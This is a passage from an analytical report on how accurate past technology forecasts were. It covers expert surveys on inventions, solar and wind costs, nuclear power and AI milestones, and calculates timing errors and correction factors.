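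That calculation may overstate the average error, because some of the 39 may have been too vague to match to an event, or may have described conditions in a certain year rather than predicting when something would happen. But even if only seven of them predicted events that had not yet happened, the average error would be above zero.

The forecasts also look too late because some of the events had already happened when the forecasters wrote, as with the forecast about deep-space antennas. The 1964 report expected the military to have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, but the bazooka already fitted that description in 1942. Mullins suspected the researchers were misreading such forecasts. Of the 12 forecasts Mullins removed for extreme errors, nine counted as too late, and in five of those nine the event came before the forecast. Smaller mistakes of the same kind probably remain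 in the data.

Both problems push the measured average towards "too late", so the true errors probably lean more towards "too early" than Mullins's conclusion suggests. Fye and colleagues found that early and late errors were balanced, but they probably also left out predicted events that never happened. Neither study is good evidence that experts' long-range forecasts are unbiased.

### Experts and trends

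Mullins also compared forecasting methods. By the 30% rule, 49% of forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded, compared with 17% of those based on expert opinion, a gap very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0001). But the comparison reflects differences between the source documents as much as between the methods. The expert forecasts were mostly 1964 predictions about inventions, while half of the trend forecasts came from a United Nations projection of urban and rural population. Population usually changes slowly, which makes it easier to forecast from a trend.

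The experts' forecasts succeeded less often than the 21% expected from uninformed guessing, although Mullins writes in the summary that every method beat such guessing. The shortfall was not statistically significant, but that doesn't mean the experts did better than guessing. In a later review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser writes that he does not find the model of guessing behind the 21% figure convincing.

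Fye and colleagues suggest that experts are best at predicting whether an event will occur and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. In their collection, events forecast by experts were the most likely to happen, whether or not they happened on time. In Mullins's data, however, only 33% of the events that experts forecast had happened by 2018, the lowest share of any method, compared with 67% for numerical trends. The experts' advantage in Fye and colleagues' collection may have come from the particular forecasts in it.

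### Japan's national surveys

Japan's government has used the Delphi method to survey experts about every five years since 1970, asking about technological developments up to 30 years ahead. During the ninth survey, in 2009–10, twelve panels classed each topic from the first five surveys as fully, partially or not realised, according to NISTEP, the government's science policy institute. IFENG's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) reports that about 70% of the topics had been at least partially realised, and also gives the results about 20 years after each survey.

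| Survey | Fully realised | Partially realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (1970) | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1991) | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The share of fully realised topics fell with every survey, but the total including partial realisation was 64% for the first survey and 68% for the fifth. The fall therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the experts became worse at forecasting. Different assessors may have interpreted "fully" differently. The organisers also gradually added questions about fundamental science, which may take longer to resolve than questions about practical devices.

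The direction of error also depends on whether partial realisation counts. Most of the dates forecast in the first survey had passed by the time of the check, but only 28% of the topics had been fully realised, so by that standard the typical forecast was too early. Including partly realised topics raises the share to 64%, and the typical forecast could then have been about right. It could still have been somewhat early, because some of those topics may have been realised after their forecast dates but before the check.

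The 64% is probably a little too high. According to the NISTEP summary of the fifth survey, the assessors checked 530 of the first survey's 644 topics. They included topics forecast for dates before 1991 and apparently added those forecast for later dates only if they had already been realised, which would raise the success rate.

These rates measure how many topics had been realised, but not how many years late the others were, so they can't be used to calculate a correction factor. Some topics were realised earlier than expected, and NISTEP's later review of the first two surveys covers these in one section and the unrealised topics in another. Results also differed considerably between the first survey's five fields, so the overall rate may be a poor guide to any one field.

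### Information and physical technologies

The difference between fields is clearer in Kott and Perconti's collection. Forecasts about sensors scored 0.95 on average, those about cyber and electronic warfare 0.94, and those about command and control 0.81. Forecasts about protection, vehicles and aircraft scored about two-thirds, and those about weapons for targets in direct view scored 0.50. When Kott and Perconti combined these categories into two groups, the 38 forecasts about gathering and processing information averaged 0.87, and the 43 about physical effects averaged 0.65.

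To test whether this gap could be due to chance, they converted the scores into passes and failures. When a score of at least 0.5 counted as a pass, 36 of the 38 information forecasts passed, compared with 30 of the 43 physical ones. A gap that large would arise less than 1% of the time if the two groups were equally predictable (p = 0.0044). When passing required a score above 0.5, 32 information forecasts and 27 physical ones passed, and the result was weaker but still significant (p = 0.035).

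These figures probably overstate the strength of the evidence. The test treats the forecasts as independent, but several of them describe much the same thing, such as drones and sensors that send pictures to troops through a network. The distinction between the groups is also unclear in places. For example, precision-guided shells count as physical, although their guidance depends on sensors and computing. Kott and Perconti describe the pattern across the seven categories before they introduce the two groups, so the scores may have influenced how they defined the groups.

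But other collections show the same pattern. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts in computing and communication were correct, compared with about 50% or less in each of the other eight fields. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why from their data.

Albright's explanation is that computers and communications equipment were already improving steadily and getting cheaper in 1967, so forecasters could extend a visible trend. The best-known trend of this kind is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Albright argues that such trends can sustain themselves because lower costs let more people experiment, and their inventions create a reason to keep improving the underlying technology. Forecasters of human hibernation had no comparable trend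 to extend.

This plausibly explains why the forecasts came true, but it doesn't establish that their dates were right. Albright's study and Kott and Perconti's both tested whether a technology had arrived by a deadline, so a computing technology that arrived fifteen years early would have counted as a success. Their results show that forecasts about information technology were too early less often than other forecasts, but many could still have been too late. Fye and colleagues provide better evidence on timing, because their test also penalised early arrivals and computing forecasts still did better.

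### Futurists and magazine lists

Professional futurists appear to do much worse than the forecasters in these collections. Dan Luu, a blogger, took Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their old predictions. He gave Patrick Dixon 10%, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Michio Kaku 3%. Several others made predictions too vague to score or too far in the future to check.

These are one person's grades, and the dispute over Kurzweil shows how much depends on the grader. Kurzweil has claimed 86% accuracy, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as off by only a year or two. Luu's 7% is for a list of predictions that a writer cited in support of that claim. Small disagreements about dates can't explain such a large gap, so the graders must have different standards for whether a prediction came true.

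Luu also graded some people he remembered as having good records, though he acknowledges that choosing them from memory could bias the comparison with the futurists. One of them, the economist Bryan Caplan, scored 100%, mainly by betting against other people's bold predictions. His record is therefore little evidence of how well anyone can predict when a new technology will arrive.

*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examines the lists of promising technologies in MIT's magazine Technology Review. These lists are even harder to compare with dated forecasts, because an editor can be right that a technology will matter without saying when it will arrive. Checking such a list can show whether the editors chose well, but measuring timing errors requires dates.

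Kurzweil's record also shows a limit of Albright's explanation, because Kurzweil relied heavily on extending trends. In 2001 he wrote that human life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and predicted that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. Luu puts the actual increase at about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. In 2016 Kurzweil expected to reach the same point by 2029, 18 years later than he had first predicted. Computing forecasters in 1967 could extend an improvement that was already under way, but Kurzweil's prediction required life expectancy to start rising several times faster than it ever had in his data.

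## The cost of solar and wind power

Albright thought that computing forecasts did well because forecasters could extend a trend already under way. Solar power had such a trend too, as the price of solar panels has fallen more than 99.8% since 1976, according to pv magazine (2023). Yet experts have repeatedly expected cheap solar and wind power to arrive later than it did. No other group of technology experts has so clearly forecast dates that were too late.

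Many of these forecasts come from expert elicitation, a structured interview or survey in which experts give probabilities or ranges instead of single numbers. An interviewer might ask an expert for a cost that the true cost has a 10% chance of falling below, then for one that it has a 10% chance of exceeding. The two answers form an 80% range. If the experts are well calibrated, about 80% of outcomes should fall inside such ranges, with the rest split evenly above and below.

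### From a price to a date

We can turn a forecast of what solar power will cost in 2030 into a timing forecast by looking up the year in which the actual cost first reached the predicted amount. According to EcoWatch's *Renewables Likely Cost Less Than Previously Thought, Study Finds*, early models predicted that solar prices would fall by about 6% a year from 2010 to 2020, but they fell by 15% a year. The article also reports that solar electricity cost $378 per megawatt-hour in 2010 and $68 in 2019. At 6% a year, that fall would have taken 28 years and ended in 2038. It took nine years, so the timing error is −19 years and the correction factor is about 0.3 (nine divided by 28).

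### What solar experts expected in 2007

Curtright, Morgan and Keith questioned 18 specialists from companies, universities and laboratories for *Expert Assessments of Future Photovoltaic Technologies* (2008). Large buyers then paid around $3.50 per watt of a module's peak output. The researchers asked how likely the price was to be $0.30 or less by 2030 and by 2050, since solar power needed roughly that price to compete with other low-carbon power stations. The first experts to reply called this "way too low", so the researchers added a second target of $1.20.

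All 18 experts gave at least a 70% chance of reaching $1.20 by 2030, and most were certain of it. One said that "a buck-twenty is easy" but "under a buck is going to be hard". Only seven thought reaching $0.30 by 2030 was more likely than not, and ten thought so for 2050. The median date by which experts thought $0.30 more likely than not was therefore between 2030 and 2050.

We can use the study's own conversion from module prices to the cost of electricity to see when solar power reached these levels. The table compares the study's results, adjusted for inflation, with EcoWatch's figures. We assume the cost fell at a steady rate between 2010 and 2019.

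| Module price | Equivalent cost of electricity, in 2019 money | Median expert's forecast | Cost reached | Timing error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.20 per watt | About $285 per megawatt-hour | Almost certainly by 2030 | About 2012 | No date to score |
| $0.30 per watt | About $70 per megawatt-hour | Between 2030 and 2050 | About 2019 | −11 to −31 years |

The experts expected to wait between 23 and 43 years for the lower price, and it took about 12, which gives a correction factor between 0.3 and 0.5. Their answers on the higher price can't count as errors, because someone who is sure the price will fall that far by 2030 may well expect it to happen in 2012.

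The electricity comparison somewhat overstates how cheap the panels became. The conversion assumed expensive finance and a site with modest sunshine, and cheaper loans or sunnier sites also lower the cost of electricity. With a capital charge of 5% a year instead of 12%, modules at around $0.50 would be enough to reach the 2019 electricity cost. But the researchers chose $0.30 because it would make solar electricity competitive, so the cost of electricity is a fair test of what they wanted to know.

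Curtright and colleagues concluded that solar power might struggle to compete in bulk electricity supply for the next 40 years. They advised governments to be cautious about large subsidies for installing existing panels, although most of their experts thought that such incentives would lower prices more than research would.

### Wind experts, surveyed twice

The best-documented forecast errors concern wind power, because the same researchers surveyed 163 experts in 2015 and 140 in 2020. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (Wiser, Rand and colleagues, 2021) reports the second survey and compares the first survey's forecasts with actual costs. Both surveys asked experts for a median forecast and an 80% range for the cost of electricity from a typical new project over its lifetime.

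Between 2014 and 2019 the cost of onshore wind power fell by 28–36%, depending on the source, and the cost of offshore wind power fell by 28–49%. Both fell further than in the median expert's low-cost scenario, which was supposed to leave only a 10% chance that costs would end up even lower.

The second survey shows that onshore wind power already cost less in 2019 than the first panel had expected it to cost in 2050. If the typical cost in 2019 was 100, the experts of 2020 expected it to be 63 by 2050. That was 43% lower than the 2015 experts' forecast for 2050, which must therefore have been about 110. The same calculation for offshore turbines fixed to the seabed gives about 110.

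On these figures, the forecast date was at least 31 years too late, and the correction factor is about 0.1. Judging by measured costs, the error seems slightly smaller. Both panels expected similar percentage falls, so the first panel must have expected onshore wind costs to fall by about 37% by 2050. By 2019 they had fallen by at most 36%, so they were close to the forecast 2050 level but may not have reached it.

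The 31-year error in timing makes the experts' mistake about costs sound worse than it was. When a forecaster expects costs to fall very slowly, a modest error in the cost becomes a very large error in the date. If the forecast levels off just above the cost that eventually occurs, it never reaches that cost, and the timing error has no limit. The experts' forecasts of turbine size did not level off in this way and were much less wrong.

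| Typical new turbine | 2014 | Forecast for 2030 | Actual in 2019 | Share of expected growth by 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onshore, North America* | 1.9 MW | 3.25 MW | 2.5 MW | 44% |
| Onshore, Europe | 2.5 MW | 3.75 MW | 3.1 MW | 48% |
| Offshore, Europe | 3.4 MW | 11 MW | 7.0 MW | 47% |

*The 2019 figure is for the United States.

At that pace, turbines would have reached the sizes forecast for 2030 in about 2025, after 11 years instead of 16. That gives a correction factor of about 0.7, so the same experts' forecasts over the same period would need very different corrections for turbine size and for cost.

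Wiser and colleagues suggest several reasons for the error. Governments began to buy wind power through competitive auctions, which put pressure on suppliers to cut costs. Offshore developers gained experience and budgeted less for things going wrong. Interest rates and steel prices also fell, and the researchers had told the experts to ignore such changes. For onshore wind, however, these changes account for only about 5% of the cost. The 2015 survey also showed experts a default figure for current costs, which may have kept their forecasts too close to it.

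The researchers had worried that people who work in wind power would be too hopeful about it. If the experts wanted cheap wind power soon, their error was the opposite of wishful thinking. The most accurate experts forecast lower costs and gave wider ranges. For onshore wind, they also tended to know about whole projects rather than single components. Whether an expert worked for a company, a university or a government made no difference to accuracy.

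Wiser and colleagues acknowledge that five years is a short test of forecasts that run to 2050. Costs could rise again. The forecast dates would still have been too late, because the timing error depends on when a cost is first reached, but the original cost forecast for 2050 might turn out to be about right.

### Too narrow as well as too high

The ranges experts give are often too narrow, whether their forecasts turn out too high or too low. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that actual values fall outside experts' ranges too often, and they describe many forecasts as seriously overconfident. Co-author Granger Morgan had also helped to run the 2007 solar study.

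They attribute part of the problem to gaps in technical experts' knowledge. A specialist in solar cells may understand the device well but know little about the policies and markets that determine how many people buy it. The 2007 interviews support this explanation. Many of the experts were unfamiliar with the capacity factor, the share of a plant's maximum output that it actually produces, and many had little first-hand knowledge of what a solar plant costs apart from its modules.

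Savage and colleagues propose that technical experts and people who understand adoption and public policy take turns revising their judgments in light of each other's. In a pilot study, forecasters who were briefed on adoption and policy gave wider ranges than those who weren't. Wider ranges would capture more outcomes but wouldn't move the middle of the forecast. A panel that expects prices to fall more slowly than they do could adopt this remedy and still predict the declines too late on average.

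*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a different remedy, used by Sievert and colleagues (2024). They asked experts to rate how complex a technology's components were and how much each had to be customised, rather than to estimate costs. They then converted the ratings into rates of cost reduction seen in similar technologies. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. This is promising, but when the researchers tested the method, they already knew that simple, standardised solar panels had become cheap.

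### Official projections

Energy agencies have made the same kind of error in forecasting solar installations. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, has repeatedly underestimated solar deployment over the past 15 years, according to Woodwell Climate Research Center (2026). The US Energy Information Administration has also underestimated the growth of renewable energy.

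Boston University's *Signs of Hope?* gives one reason why the American projections were too low. They assumed that existing policies would continue, but governments kept adding policies that favoured renewable energy. An agency can fairly reply that such a projection describes what would happen without new laws and isn't a forecast. The fusion planners of 1976 had a similar defence, since they had assumed funding that never came, but their error was in the opposite direction.

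Some models were built in a way that made accurate solar forecasts very unlikely. *The momentum of the solar energy transition* suggests that modellers relied on outdated data and limited how far costs could fall and how much solar power could be installed. A model with a minimum price of $50 can't forecast $40, so once the actual price drops below $50, its forecasts will always be too high.

Errors in cost and deployment forecasts also reinforce each other. Cheaper panels attract more buyers, and the extra production makes panels cheaper still. A forecaster who underestimates next year's sales will therefore expect too high a price the year after, and so underestimate sales again.

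*Are we too pessimistic?*, a recent review by Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues, concludes that projections for solar power, wind power and batteries still overestimate actual costs around the world. It covers 40 studies and 150 long-term scenarios, according to pv magazine's *The future arrived early* (2025). Another pv magazine article reports that the cost of lithium-ion batteries for energy storage fell from $450 to about $175 per kilowatt-hour by 2020, when even the lowest projections were around $250.

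### Did the experts ignore the learning curve?

The usual explanation for this is that experts overlooked the learning curve, also called the experience curve or Wright's law. On a learning curve, the cost of a product falls by a constant percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles. For solar modules that percentage, called the learning rate, is about 22.5%, according to climatechange.ie. A module that costs $1 today would cost about 78 cents after one doubling and 60 cents after two.

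To predict from the learning curve when costs will reach a given level, a forecaster also needs to know how fast production will grow. At a learning rate of 22.5%, a fall from $3.50 to $0.30 takes nearly ten doublings of total production, or about 800-fold growth. An expert in 2007 could have known the learning rate exactly and still have expected that growth to take decades. Underestimating deployment therefore explains the forecasting error at least as well as neglecting the curve does.

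The learning curve also looked unreliable at the time. Curtright and colleagues noted that module prices had not fallen as expected in the previous decade, even though capacity had grown nearly tenfold. They suspected a shortage of silicon but thought the industry might also be learning more slowly as it matured. They cited an analysis in which mature silicon technology would struggle to reach $1 even if the old learning rate held. The experts' caution about prices below a dollar was therefore consistent with at least one analysis based on the learning curve.

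The explanation fails more clearly for onshore wind. The 2015 experts' median forecast agreed with the historical learning rate, usually estimated at 10–20% per doubling, but costs fell by 35–46% per doubling between 2014 and 2019. Extending the historical curve would have produced the same error. The 2020 panel again forecast a fall close to the historical rate, about 13% per doubling, after costs had fallen about three times as fast for five years.

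Extrapolating from past costs would have produced even worse forecasts for offshore wind, since some studies showed its costs rising from 2000 to 2014. Experts correctly expected costs to start falling, but they underestimated the drop. According to Quartz, the energy researcher Ajay Gambhir compared several 2014 forecasts with the outcome and found that costs had fallen much faster than any of them predicted.

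### Experts against simple trends

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) made the most direct comparison of experts' forecasts with those of statistical models that extrapolate past trends, in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They studied six energy technologies that had both expert forecasts and cost records. For each, the models forecast 2019 costs using only data available up to some past year. Some models used Wright's law, and others assumed a constant percentage fall in cost per year, as in Moore's law.

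The models' 90% ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' median forecasts were closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. But in an account published by CMCC, an Italian climate research centre, the researchers warn against concluding that models are generally better, because the comparison covered few technologies and at most ten years.

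Experts and models both tended to overestimate costs. For five of the six technologies, their median forecasts for 2019 were higher than the actual cost. On its own, this is weak evidence of a consistent bias, because if each median were equally likely to be too high or too low, at least five of six would fall on the same side about 22% of the time. The six technologies are also related, so one change in energy policy could have lowered several costs at once. Meng and colleagues attribute the shared error to changes across the whole energy sector.

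Extending the past trend was also more accurate in a longer solar forecast. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* took solar costs from 1977 to 2009 and extended them at a constant rate of decline, although prices had recently been rising. This gave a forecast for 2020 of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, with a range of 3 to 12. EcoWatch's figure for 2019 is equivalent to 6.8 cents. The comparison is inexact because the forecast was for home systems, which usually cost more per unit of electricity than large plants. Even so, the forecast was much closer than that of the 2007 panel, whose median expert expected electricity at about that cost only after 2030.

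Simple extrapolation has beaten the experts on solar power and in the comparison of six technologies, but it would have done no better than the 2015 panel on onshore wind. Researchers have also tested such methods on past data for more than 50 technologies and found them reliable, and Way et al. (2022) used them to argue that a rapid move to clean energy would save trillions of dollars. But these tests require long cost records, so they leave out technologies that failed early. Forecasters also have to choose what to extrapolate. *The structure of technological learning* finds that for the machines that make green hydrogen, reasonable versions of the learning curve give materially different forecasts even with the same learning rate.

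### Nuclear power

Energy experts do not always underestimate how fast costs will fall, as nuclear power shows. Energy models have tended to be much too optimistic about nuclear power, which climatechange.ie describes as falling short of their projections "again and again". Cost estimates for new plants were already rising when Curtright and colleagues wrote. They cite a 2003 MIT study that put electricity from new reactors at $67 per megawatt-hour and a later analysis that put it at about $90. Inflation explains less than half of the increase.

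If the actual price moves away from the price a forecaster expected, the full size of the timing error is not yet known and the error grows every year, as it does for fusion. Forecasters therefore expected cheap nuclear power too early and cheap solar power too late.

The most likely reason for the difference is that factories make identical solar modules in huge numbers, so manufacturers can make many small improvements and copy them quickly. Builders assemble a few large reactors on site, often to different designs, and have far fewer chances to learn. Experts may allow too little for this difference. In the 2030 forecasts that Meng and colleagues produced for ten technologies, the models gave lower costs than the experts did for technologies built from many small units, and higher costs for the others. This pattern would appear if experts expected moderate progress for every technology,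 but nobody can check the forecasts until 2030.

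## AI researchers' forecasts from the 1950s to the large surveys

The first AI researchers forecast dates with almost no record of progress to work from, whereas solar experts in 2007 had thirty years of prices to extend. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, forecast in the journal *Operations Research* that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it from competing. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, which was almost four times as long as they had forecast.

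| Forecast | Date forecast | Outcome | Timing error by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958: a computer is world chess champion | 1968 | Deep Blue beats Kasparov in 1997 | +29 years |
| Simon and Newell, 1958: a computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | 1968 | A program proves the Robbins conjecture in 1996 | +28 years, if that counts |
| Simon, 1965: machines can do any work a man can do | 1985 | Not yet | At least +41 years |
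| Marvin Minsky, 1967: the problem of creating AI is largely solved within a generation | About 1997 | Disputed | More than +25 years |

All four forecasts were too early, but two of the errors depend on how we read the wording. Mathematicians had failed to prove the Robbins conjecture since the 1930s, but a person had proposed it, so the program that proved it did not discover it. Minsky's forecast is hard to score because researchers disagree about whether AI has arrived. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers, in which 22.3% said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) already exists. The pollsters defined AGI as a system that matches a well-trained human across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Simon's forecast also covered physical work, so it is still unresolved.

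These forecasts are famous because they failed, and some forecasts from outside the field failed by being too late. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that a computer might take a hundred years to beat humans at the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016, about 81 years sooner than Hut had suggested.

AI researchers also became more careful. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes how early promises gave the field a bad reputation during the periods of disappointment called "AI winters", and how academics then avoided predictions. If so, a correction factor based on 1960s forecasts would fit later ones poorly.

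### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

For *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for patterns in a collection of 257 statements about the future of AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of these dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that they could not distinguish experts' predictions from those of non-experts.

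The comparison with non-experts was a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace, who leads the forecasting project AI Impacts, pointed out that the public dataset didn't divide people into experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each person made their prediction, and they agreed the finding was wrong. When AI Impacts classified the forecasters itself, those who worked specifically on general AI tended to give earlier dates than other AI researchers.

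People still repeat the original claim. A Breezyscroll article on a later survey cites an unnamed 2012 study, apparently this one, as showing that experts predict AI no more accurately than the public. Even without the mistake, the comparison could have shown only that the two groups named similar dates, not which group was more accurate, because human-level AI had not arrived.

The cluster at 15 to 25 years resembles the joke that fusion is always decades away. The predicted date can keep receding even if forecasts are unbiased, but then about half of the twenty-year forecasts should come true within twenty years. None of the forecasts due before 2012 had come true by then, so the early forecasts were too early as a group. However, they all concerned the same event, so their errors aren't independent, and people who expect AI soon may be more likely to say so in public. A survey avoids some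 of this selection problem by asking everyone the same questions.

### Thirty-two milestones

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. The survey covered human-level AI and 32 narrower milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. For each milestone, researchers gave the number of years until it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

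Levermore (2023) compared the median answers with what AI could do by February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. Because "feasible" allowed a laboratory a year to do the work, he used the forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey. He estimated that the researchers had expected about nine milestones by then, and judged that ten had happened.

Levermore then calculated a Brier score for the forecasts, using the latest probability whose date had passed for each milestone. For example, if researchers gave a milestone a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, he used 10% at 5.5 years. The score was 0.21. To test whether a correction would have helped, he moved every forecast later or sooner by a factor of 1.5. Moving them later worsened the score to 0.26 (0.27 elsewhere in the same post), and moving them sooner worsened it to 0.29. Shifts by a factor of 1.2 also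 worsened the score.

His rounding affects these comparisons. Many milestones had a 10% chance at five years and a 50% chance at ten, so a large enough shift makes their probability jump from 10% to 50%. Drawing straight lines between the dates in his table avoids the jumps and also shows how many milestones the researchers would have expected with each shift.

| Forecasts | Levermore's Brier score | Brier score with straight lines | Milestones expected |
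|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times later | 0.26–0.27 | 0.23 | About 5 |
| As given | 0.21 | 0.22 | About 9 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 | 0.25 | About 15 |

The original forecasts still score best, but by a smaller margin. Applying Levermore's own rounding to his table gives about 0.25 for the sooner shift instead of 0.29, so part of the difference is unexplained. The number of milestones reached is easier to interpret. Levermore was 90% confident that it was between 7 and 15. Even 7 is more than the researchers would have expected if they had given dates 1.5 times later, so the record gives little support for thinking that their dates should have been that much later. Fifteen is what they would have expected with dates 1.5 times sooner. Levermore thought his count was probably conservative, because he included only achievements that laboratories had made public.

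The researchers' score comes more from judging the overall pace than from knowing which tasks would come first. Someone who gave all 32 milestones the same 28% chance (nine divided by 32) would have scored 0.22. Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the milestones once and got 0.31, which is much worse, but the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. So the researchers had some idea of which tasks were easier, but not enough to do better than a forecaster who ignored the differences. Levermore found that text generation and coding had advanced faster than the researchers expected, and robotics and game playing more slowly.

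### "Just right"

A few months later, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander summed up the 2016 forecasts as "just right" in *Through a Glass Darkly*. He compared the date by which forecasters gave each milestone a 50% chance with the date it happened, and reported that six forecasts were too early and six too late. By the dates in his table, eight were too early, one of them by only half a year, and six were too late. The difference is too small to show a directional error.

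Alexander and Levermore agreed on ten achievements but disagreed about an eleventh, which was writing a high-school history essay that would get a high grade. Levermore judged that AI could not yet do this as of February 2023. Alexander counted it as achieved in 2023, the year the researchers had forecast. Counting it would raise Levermore's score from 0.21 to about 0.24, a change as large as some of the differences between the shifted forecasts.

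Alexander's tally also mixes resolved and unresolved forecasts. The six milestones that arrived ahead of schedule were all forecast for 2026. Nine others forecast for that year had not happened, but he couldn't count those forecasts as too early until the year had passed. Levermore's comparison of nine expected milestones with ten achieved avoids this problem because it includes milestones that were not yet due.

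### Has the verdict changed by 2026?

At least one of the long-range forecasts turned out to be far too late. The researchers gave AI a 50% chance of matching the best entrants by 2051 in the Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, compared with 90 for the best student. The problems were a year old, so the model did not face the same conditions as the students. If the result counts, the timing error was about −26 years and the correction factor about 0.3.

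Together with the essay, this brings the number of milestones reached to at least 12. On the straight-line reading, the researchers expected about 18 to be feasible by the summer of 2026, or by the summer of 2027 with Levermore's extra year. Whether the other six have happened is largely a matter of judgment, because someone has to choose the languages, the listeners and the test for milestones such as "translate as well as a fluent human", "read aloud indistinguishably from a human" and "compose a song indistinguishable from one by Taylor Swift". Since 12 is a minimum, the gap between 12 and 18 does not show that the 2016 forecasts have become too early overall.

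The Putnam forecast matters more for AI timelines than most of the others because its horizon was 35 years. Only four of the 32 milestones had a median date after 2026, so the good result in 2023 was mainly evidence about forecasts of up to ten years. We can't yet measure the average error of the four long-range forecasts, because so far only those that were too late can be scored.

### The same questions in 2022

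In the summer of 2022, Grace again surveyed researchers from NeurIPS and ICML, only about 6% of whom had taken part in 2016. The new answers were much less accurate. By June 2023, Alexander counted nine milestones that had arrived earlier than forecast and none later. His list omits two milestones that he had earlier dated to 2021 and 2022, so the total should arguably be eleven.

The absence of late arrivals is uninformative, because even the earliest median date on the list was 2024. However, eight of the nine had arrived before the date by which the researchers gave them even a 10% chance. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and met five of the milestones, according to Alexander's three judges. The researchers had expected those five to take four to ten years.

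Some of the other milestones had already been met before the survey. A program called Pluribus beat leading poker players in 2019, but the 2022 panel expected AI to reach that level in 2027. Respondents may have assumed that a survey about the future would not list past achievements, and so thought the questions meant something harder. This explanation doesn't apply to the five milestones that ChatGPT met, which were still in the future when the researchers answered.

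Alexander suspects that many researchers answer with a length of time that sounds reasonable, whatever the year. He cites Platt's law, named after the writer Charles Platt, which holds that forecasts always put transformative AI about thirty years away. Between 2016 and 2022, the median milestone date moved three years later. It would have moved six years if researchers always gave the same number of years, and not at all if they kept to the same dates.

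On this view, the good result in 2016 was partly luck. A researcher who says "seven years" about any moderately hard task will look accurate if AI happens to solve it seven years later, but too pessimistic if asked again a year before it is solved. But the 2022 panel revised some forecasts substantially. It moved the Putnam date from 2051 to 2027, which was only about two years too late. It also moved the date for proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal from 2066 to 2037. According to VentureBeat, researchers in the 2023 survey put that same task 22 years away, in 2045.

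### How wording moves the date by decades

The main question in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* was about high-level machine intelligence, defined as the point "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to consider whether machines could do the work, regardless of whether anyone would adopt them. They could ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

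Other respondents were asked when labour would be fully automated, meaning that machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The two definitions seem nearly equivalent, since an occupation consists of tasks. In 2016 the combined forecasts gave an even chance of machines reaching this standard for every task by 2061 and for every occupation by 2138, a difference of 77 years. Respondents asked about full automation first considered several individual occupations, which may have reminded them how varied human work is.

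Asking for a date instead of a probability also changes the answer. When Grace and her colleagues asked when there would be a 50% chance of machine intelligence, the median answer was in 40 years. When they asked how likely it was within 40 years, the median answer was 30%. Similarly, when asked when AI would have an even chance of writing a song good enough for the American top forty, researchers said ten years, but when asked how likely this was within ten years, they said 27.5%. Across ten milestones, however, Levermore found that asking for a probability gave a later forecast for five, the same forecast for three and an earlier one for two.

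The method of summarising the answers also affects the forecast. The usual figure from the 2016 survey, 2061, comes from combining the respondents' probability curves, while the median answer of 40 years gives 2056. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND, that framing can move a forecast by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. Language models drafted most of the review's text under the researchers' direction.

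These differences limit how well forecasts can be corrected for past error. If two versions of a question give dates 77 years apart, at least one must be badly wrong no matter when machines reach that level, unless the definitions describe very different events. Multiplying the time remaining in both forecasts by the same factor would not make them agree.

### Four surveys and the revision test

Nobody can check the accuracy of forecasts for high-level machine intelligence yet, but AI Impacts has asked almost the same question four times. The table combines its figures with figures for individual years from Alexander, Sarma and colleagues, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

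| Survey | Respondents | Machine intelligence, 50% chance | Years away | Full automation of labour, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

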